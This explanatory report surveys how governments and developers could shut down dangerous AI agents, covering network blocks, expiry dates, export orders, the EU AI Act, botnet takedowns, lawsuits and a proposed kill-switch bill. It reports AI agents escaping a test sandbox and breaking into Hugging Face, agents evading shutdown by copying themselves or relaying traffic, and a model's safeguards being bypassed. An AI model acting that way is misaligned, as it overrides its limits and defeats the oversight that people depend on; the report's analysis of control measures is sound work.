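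Blocking an IP address can also block unrelated websites, because many sites often share one. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers obeying a copyright order blocked a handful of IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The providers' customers lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. Blocking a website's name is more precise but easier to evade, since software can connect by IP address instead. An agent can also send its traffic through a relay that the provider has not blocked. Network blocks are therefore most useful for limiting damage while somebody finds the machine.

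### Expiry dates and spending caps

All these interventions require someone to notice the agent and act. A limit built in at the start does not, so it can work even if the deployer has died or forgotten about the agent. Examples include Zittrain's proposed step counter and an expiry date on each permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sets out a design in which an agent that passes a permission to another agent can make it expire sooner but not later. If Martin's agent may send email until 6 p.m., any agent it passes that permission to must also stop sending email by 6 p.m. Without this rule, an agent could keep its work going past the deadline by handing it to a new agent every hour.

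Expiry dates also have limits. Zhu and Wang note that a service may check a credential when it accepts a job and never check it again, so the job can finish after the credential has expired. If software renews the permission automatically, the date hardly limits anything. Requiring a person to renew it would reveal that the deployer had gone, but it could also stop a useful agent because that person was on holiday. If permissions are very short-lived, a fault at the company that renews them could halt every agent that depends on it.

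Spending caps limit how much damage an agent can do and how long it can run. If the agent in Zittrain's example cost $2 a day to run, its $500 budget would last 250 days. A 30-day expiry date would stop it after it had spent $60. A cap on total spending works only if the agent can't earn money or find another way to pay.

A cap that covers both a harmful agent and a legitimate business can also stop the business. In a post on OpenAI's customer forum, *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, a business owner says that a thief used a stolen key and ran up disputed charges, and that the account then went over its quota, which cut off the owner's service to customers. The owner's claims are unverified.

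Some researchers propose building controls into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. If nobody renewed the licence, the chips would stop, whatever software they were running. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology needed hardening against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it into all cutting-edge chips. Older chips without the mechanism would keep working.

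### Stopping many copies

Suppose an agent has N copies on separate hosts, and each host obeys a shutdown order with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that every copy stops is then p^N. If each host has a 99% chance of complying, the chance of stopping every copy is about 90% for ten hosts and 37% for a hundred. To have a 90% chance of stopping all hundred, each host would need about a 99.9% chance of complying.

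If a hundred hosts each run one copy of an agent and each has a 99% chance of complying with a shutdown order, one copy survives on average. If that copy can only send spam, the order has removed 99% of the problem, but if it can copy itself to new hosts, the authorities may soon have to start again. A second round of orders would help if the surviving copy had not spread and its host had failed to comply only by mistake. If each remaining host again had a 99% chance of complying, the chance of having stopped all hundred copies would rise to 99%.

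Treating the hosts as independent ignores whatever they have in common. If all hundred obey the same court or use the same shutdown software, they may succeed or fail together, which can make a complete shutdown more likely than 37%. In the extreme case, where one decision determines what every host does, the chance of a complete shutdown is 99%.

The calculation also assumes that all hosts are equally reliable. If 99 of 100 hosts always comply and one never does, average compliance is 99%, but the chance of stopping every copy is zero. A deployer who wants the agent to survive will look for a host that ignores orders. Finally, the formula covers only copies that the authorities know about.

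### RAND's study of extreme measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what might work if such copies had spread around the world. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat and looked at three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The analysis is preliminary and does not estimate what the measures would cost, but two of them would cause enormous harm to people.

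One measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many computers might survive because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it roughly tenfold. The attack could cripple the power grid that people need while leaving the AI able to recover. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

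Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. Network companies could withdraw the routes that guide traffic, but the American government would need control of nearly all the largest companies, many of which are abroad. Shutting down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of their 12 operators are American. However, stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. None of these steps would delete the AI, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

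The remaining measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. One type would spread across computers and use up their processing power, and another would find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers them more likely to work than the other measures, but they remain speculative. They would need to break into computers around the world and might themselves escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread globally, so governments should concentrate on prevention and agree joint plans before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre. Where the authorities know which machines to target, he expects these to work better than a nuclear pulse and do far less damage.

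## Shutdown powers that governments already have

No American statute gives an official a general power to switch off an AI agent. To stop a model or harmful software, governments have used laws written for other purposes, such as controlling exports or punishing hackers. These laws can work quickly, but each applies only to certain people and machines.

### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive security work. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.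 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order did not apply to American users, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer whose agent relied on Fable 5 could have switched it to an older model.

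Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence from then on. Export rules normally list publicly which goods need a licence, and the government usually publishes a draft and invites comments before changing them. The Commerce Department had often used "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that such letters were not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

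Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve these letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

The two sides disagree about whether there was an emergency. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that several older models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Kessler told the committee that the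 decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The letter gave no evidence for this risk. Most of the public detail therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the flaw minor.

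On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The order had served mainly as leverage in a negotiation, in which Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about ways around their safeguards.

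### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further, requiring a licence even for civilians from countries not on that list, such as Canada.

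A more basic difficulty is that answering a foreigner's question to a model may not be an export at all. Sending a file of weights abroad clearly is one. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can also count, under the deemed-export rule. But a user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answer, not its weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated the remote use of software as outside its rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power.

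The department has two possible answers. One is that foreign laboratories can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) suggests the other, that some individual outputs could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt both. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from them, so the possibility of copying a model does not seem to be enough to trigger the rule. The letter also restricted the models themselves, not any kind of output. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary users,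 who made up nearly everyone it affected.

No court had tested any of this before the models returned. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026), but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, when the order had been in force for 18 days. A judge may therefore decide that there is nothing left to rule on. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows how slowly such cases can move. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which kept its models out of defence work but did not stop them running for anyone else. Anthropic sued in March, and in late August a judge found that officials had illegally punished it for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court took the Pentagon's side in a related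 case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

Export control has some odd gaps as a way of stopping agents. The letter to Anthropic led to a shutdown only because the company could not tell which of its users were American. If developers had verified every customer's nationality, as some proposals for tracing agents would require, the letter would have cut off foreigners and left every American's agent running. It also allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep using both models. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July never left OpenAI, so a similar letter to OpenAI would have taken some employees off the project without ending the tests. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that export control does little about open-weight models after release, when export rules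 can work only at other chokepoints.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The order also changed how other companies behaved. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government created one anyway. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It launched the model more widely after officials reportedly gave their approval on 8 July. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the same connection at the House hearing, saying that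 companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

The administration reportedly finished the details of the scheme in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the scheme covered, who had access to its text and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. That month, a new White House group told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc reports that the group warned it would not tolerate delay.

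Conner mainly worries about favouritism. Without public rules, officials could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access, and nobody outside would know. He offers no evidence that they have done so, and he accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure and court review. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

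Informal government pressure works best before a release, on a handful of large companies that expect to deal with the government again. It doesn't help someone an agent is already harassing.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union has written shutdown powers into its AI Act of 2024, but they start on different dates.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Basic duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
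| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Originally 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | Originally 2 August 2027; 2 August 2028 under the same deal |

The high-risk rules come closest to requiring an off switch. Suppose a recruitment firm uses an agent to reject job applicants. The agent's supplier must design it so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The recruitment firm must assign a competent person to oversee the agent. If the firm has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the supplier and the authorities.

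National authorities can also intervene. If an authority investigates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act, it must order the company responsible to correct the fault, withdraw the system from sale or recall it. A recall can include disabling copies that customers already have. The authority sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days, and can ban the system if the company does nothing. Three weeks is reasonable for a biased recruitment tool, but an attack like the one in July, which took less than five days, could be over before the deadline.

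The authority also could not use the Act against many agents, because it must first find a breach, and most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An agent like Martin's, which looks for charitable donors, would probably not count as high-risk, so few of the requirements would apply to it.

The Commission's powers apply to the underlying model. It can demand documents from the developer and test the model through the ordinary customer interface or by examining the source code. If it has serious concerns about a systemic risk, meaning an EU-wide danger from the most capable models, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Act calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15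 million, whichever is higher. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

Unlike Lutnick's letter, this procedure has published grounds and a right to be heard. But it applies to a whole model, and only in one market. If a model were withdrawn from Europe, an agent in Texas could still use it to message people in Paris. The Commission has no power to enter a data centre and turn off the machines, so a withdrawal depends on the developer complying under threat of a fine.

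It is disputed whether the Act covers accidents during testing. It excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. If the exclusion applies to such accidents, the Commission could do nothing about an experimental model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

There are three arguments against applying the exclusion. First, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. Second, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had begun to release GPT-5.6 two weeks before the break-in. If the release included Europe, the later tests were not pre-release tests, although OpenAI could argue that a version with reduced safeguards was a different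 model. Third, the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a preamble only helps judges interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The case for the exclusion therefore looks fairly strong for the research model and much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Italy's privacy regulator has already used data protection law to take an AI service offline. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The regulator had to find only that OpenAI was probably mishandling personal data, not that the model was dangerous. A regulator would have the same grounds to act if an agent copied the details of 3,000 European donors, but not if it attacked a power station without using anyone's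 personal data.

### Deleting software from other people's computers

The powers described so far all work by giving an order to a company. Police have sometimes acted on the software directly, as with botnets, which are groups of computers that an intruder has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Courts have allowed police to remove the infection without asking the owners first.

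An American operation that ended in January 2025 targeted PlugX, a program that lets hackers control Windows computers and steal files. The Justice Department said the Chinese government had paid a hacking group to develop this version, which spread on USB sticks. Every infected computer regularly contacted one fixed internet address for instructions. In September 2023, after the hackers had apparently abandoned the address, the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. Sekoia could then see which computers contacted it and reply to them.

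The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania in August 2024. An American magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only in their own district, but since December 2016 a federal rule has let one judge approve remote searches across the country if a hacker has damaged computers in at least five districts. A search warrant gives investigators no more than 14 days to act, so an operation lasting months needed several.

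The warrants allowed the FBI to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. The FBI first tested the deletion command and reported that it did not affect anything else on a computer or collect the owner's files. When an infected computer next called in, the reply triggered a self-delete function that the hackers had built into PlugX. The program erased the files it had made, removed the settings that restarted it with Windows, shut itself down and deleted what was left. Martin's agent had a nightly timer, so it would have needed the same kind of removal.

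The rule on remote searches requires investigators to make reasonable efforts to tell the computer's owner about the search. The FBI knew the computers' internet addresses but not the owners' names, so it asked internet providers to pass on the notice. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The operation could not reach computers that were offline or clean infected USB sticks, from which PlugX could spread again.

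In an earlier, more cautious operation in 2011, a court let the authorities send infected computers a command that stopped a program called Coreflood but left it in place. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the authorities' server had to keep repeating the command. The FBI asked owners for written consent before it deleted anything. Judges could also handle AI agents in two steps, quickly allowing the authorities to stop an agent but requiring better evidence before anyone erases it.

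The PlugX case is a close precedent for removing an agent. The program was running with nobody directing it, on machines whose owners did not know it was there, and the court did not need to find the hackers or bring them before it. The precedent fits best where an agent has broken into somebody else's computer. If OpenAI's agents had in July left copies of themselves on hacked machines in five districts, a judge could probably have authorised their removal under the same rule.

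The precedent is weaker for most agents, because they run on computers that their deployers own or rent. Nobody hacked Martin's server, so the 2016 rule would not apply to it. Police could use an ordinary warrant to seize the agent's files from the host, but they would need good reason to believe that the files were evidence of a crime. A break-in that no person intended may not be a crime. Deleting Martin's agent might also destroy his business records, whereas PlugX had no lawful use.

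The technique may not work on AI agents either. PlugX had its own delete command and always contacted the same address. An agent may lack both, and investigators would then have to write software to break in and remove it, with more risk to the owner's machine. An agent with working credentials could also move to another host in minutes, whereas PlugX stayed where it was for the 16 months between Sekoia's purchase and the last warrant. An American warrant covers only computers in the United States. French police ran their own operation with Sekoia, and other countries had to decide under their own laws whether to join.

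### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys one can be fined or jailed for contempt. Injunctions are the most flexible of the existing powers because a judge can write one to fit the case, such as an order to shut down one agent, hand over its logs or cancel its credentials. A judge can also act within a day. If waiting would cause irreparable harm, American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without hearing the other side.

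A victim can sue without knowing who the defendant is. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unidentified operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. A federal court in Virginia secretly ordered VeriSign, the company that maintains the list of .com addresses, to disable 277 addresses that the operators used to control the botnet. Microsoft tried to notify the operators only afterwards. The charity whose donor list was stolen could likewise sue "John Doe" and ask the judge to order the host to suspend the server.

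It should ask for that expressly. A federal injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly acts together with him. A cloud company that only rents him a server could argue that it is not acting together with him, and keep renting it to him until a court addresses an order to the company. The charity would also need a good legal claim against somebody, and it may not have one if both Martin and the developer took reasonable care.

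Regulators can sometimes get a model deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. The settlement required the company to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had built from them. The commission sought the deletion because of how Everalbum had made the models, and did not have to show that they were dangerous to use.

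### California v. OpenAI

The largest attempt to use these powers after the July attack is a civil suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His office had opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

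The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. It rejects the idea of a rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in a flawed environment, and then missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public.

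The suit rests on two laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested models under strict control. This is a fairly conventional claim, since a court can compare what the company promised with what it did. The state also does not have to prove that OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, whereas the need to prove intent is what makes a hacking prosecution so difficult.

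The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering interference with rights shared by a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. It lets a court order the defendant to remove the danger, which suits a continuing risk better than a claim for past damage. Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use in homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI will presumably argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right the public shares, and it has already taken steps to prevent another.

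Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, but could reach billions of dollars if it counted every user who received a false assurance.

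OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Other companies having the same problem is a weak defence to a claim about what OpenAI told the public. The new safeguards matter more, because a judge may see less need for an order against a company that has already made changes. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over different harms, mainly to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT. Like California's suit, Florida's claims deceptive practices and public nuisance and seeks an injunction (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

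Bonta filed his suit four months after the attack, when OpenAI had long since shut down the model responsible. If he wins, a court could supervise how the company tests its next models and impose fines or worse if it disobeys. That would be a stronger check on OpenAI than any that existed in July, but only after a lengthy case. The state would still have no official who could order a halt during an attack. Two days after the filing, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California an emergency power to shut down rogue agents (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026).

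## Proposed powers to order a developer to shut a system down

Newsom's proposal is one of several that would let an official or a court order a developer to halt a dangerous AI system. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a federal bill that would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

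In late November the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. If it lapses, he will have more influence over a second attempt, because Democrats take control of the House in January and on 18 November elected him to chair their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their House leadership.

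### Who must be able to shut down what

A company would fall under the Act if it ran an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offered that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company need not have trained the model itself, so a software firm that earned $500 million from a product built on another developer's model would apparently qualify.

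The Secretary would value the computing at prevailing American cloud prices, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold could change with the market. At $2.50 an hour per chip, for example, $100 million pays for 20,000 chips running for about twelve weeks. If the price fell to $2, the same training would cost $80 million, and the law might no longer cover the system even though it had not changed.

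CISA would have 90 days after enactment to revise these definitions by rule, and would then revise them every year. It would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers release their weights. The thresholds in the bill are therefore only a starting point. CISA could close gaps in the definitions, but it could also tailor them to a particular company.

Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, block users' access, shut the whole system down, or suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. Suspending one account matters most for agents, because it would let a developer stop Martin's fundraising agent without cutting off other customers. CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

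The bill does not require companies to practise a shutdown, though CISA could add this requirement in its rules. Within 180 days, CISA would publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. They would also include a system hiding a capability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or can shut it down.

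The broadest category is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. All four categories exclude anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing.

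Only one of the categories requires harm. If a coding agent hid a failed test from its company's monitoring software, it would arguably have concealed an action, even if nobody was harmed. The company would then have to report the incident within 15 days of learning about it, and the Secretary could in principle issue an order. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It would therefore be fairly easy to show that the Secretary has the power to issue an order, and most disputes would be about how far the order may go.

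### From order to appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The company must then preserve the system's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Keeping the weights protects evidence and lets the company restart the system if the order was a mistake, but it also leaves a copy that somebody could steal.

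CISA would check compliance through an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or another forensic review, so it would not have to rely on the company's word. An inspector might have found the saved version of the research model that OpenAI overlooked until July 29.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the company asks at the last moment, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide, so a mistaken order could last a week before a decision is due. If the Secretary does not respond by then, the request fails.

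The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill doesn't require the company to petition the Secretary first, and federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it. A company with a strong case could ask for a suspension on the Monday afternoon. If it lost, the order could continue indefinitely, because the bill sets no expiry date and doesn't require the Secretary to renew the order.

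A company that broke the emergency provisions could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A system earning $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so its owner would lose far more by defying an order than by obeying it. But a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day, and its owner might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The Secretary would also have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine. In an emergency, the stronger threat would be a lawsuit in which the Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction ordering the shutdown.

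The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency. OpenAI needed nine days to shut down the last known copy of its model, so it could have missed an order's deadline, blamed a defect and paid no penalty.

### The Hugging Face test

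*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind two events of the summer, the Hugging Face attack and the export order against Anthropic, but the bill's text does not fit either event well.

The exclusion for testing is the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". OpenAI could therefore argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing.

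The government would reply that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. It could add that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI had lost control of this environment. That is a good answer on red-teaming, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to controlled environments. A judge could reasonably decide for either side.

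The drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, so the exclusion could cover many of the incidents that Lieu cites as reasons to pass the bill. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system reaches computers whose owners have not agreed to the test.

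If the exclusion did not apply, the government would need to fit the attack into a category. Nobody has shown $100 million in damage. Loss of control looks more promising, but its definition depends on the system's goal, and OpenAI intended its agents to pass the test, though not by breaking into another company. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) illustrates the danger with Lieu's son, who would come home without milk if he couldn't pay for it, whereas an agent might rob a bank for the money. The agent's goal in that example is what the parent wanted, and only the method is wrong. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, so a court would probably stretch the definition to cover forbidden methods, though clearer wording would make that unnecessary.

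The timing would also have been awkward, because nobody knew until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's, so the Secretary could not have known which company to order. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, and OpenAI was shutting the tests down itself. An earlier incident report might have helped more, but that depended on OpenAI recognising the incident. If it had treated the security alert of 27 June as one, its report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

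The export order responded to a risk of future misuse, when none of the bill's four kinds of incident had clearly occurred. Lieu describes the power as covering a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the emergency provision applies only when an incident "has occurred". The bill mentions a "credible risk" only among the factors CISA is to consider when deciding which capabilities companies must maintain. If Congress wants the Secretary to be able to act before an incident occurs, it will have to change the emergency provision too.

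### Systems that the bill may miss

It is unclear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage in July. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but the wording also permits a wider reading. The definition of a covered company includes requirements about customers and revenue, while the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI might therefore qualify through its commercial products and then have to keep an off switch for its large research models too.

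Under the narrower reading, the revenue would have to come from the particular model. GPT-5.6 came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the law would not cover it until 2027, however many people used it. CISA could avoid this by treating successive versions as one system. A laboratory that sold nothing would not be covered under either reading.

The bill's revenue test would also exempt smaller developers. A company could spend $150 million on computing and earn $400 million from the resulting system without having to keep an off switch. The test spares young companies a cost and focuses on systems with many paying customers, whose failure would affect the most people. But an agent that can break into a hospital is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns. The bill also exempts companies that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

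In a CNBC interview reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem", because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it. He did not rule out including them later in an alert system.

His bill is more complicated than his answer suggests, because it contains no express exemption for open weights. A company that earned $500 million from running an open-weight model for customers would seem to fall under the bill, and it could switch off its own copies but not anyone else's. If CISA read "shut down such technology" to mean every copy, no large company could release weights and still comply. CISA could prevent this by limiting the duty to copies that the company controls.

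The bill is also weak against people who use agents maliciously. Lieu asks what would happen if someone gave a model bad intent, but loss of control requires a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. In Zittrain's example, an agent harasses a person on its deployer's orders, so the deployer intends the harassment. The developer presumably does not, so whether this counts as loss of control may depend on whether the goal must be unintended by both of them or only one. The harassment would also fall far short of the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage, so the victim would need an injunction or the developer's voluntary help.

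### California's layers

In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to build in the ability to shut them down, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. The next year he signed a milder law, *California SB 53* (2025), which mainly covers transparency and reporting. It treats a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk but does not give any official the power to shut such a model down.

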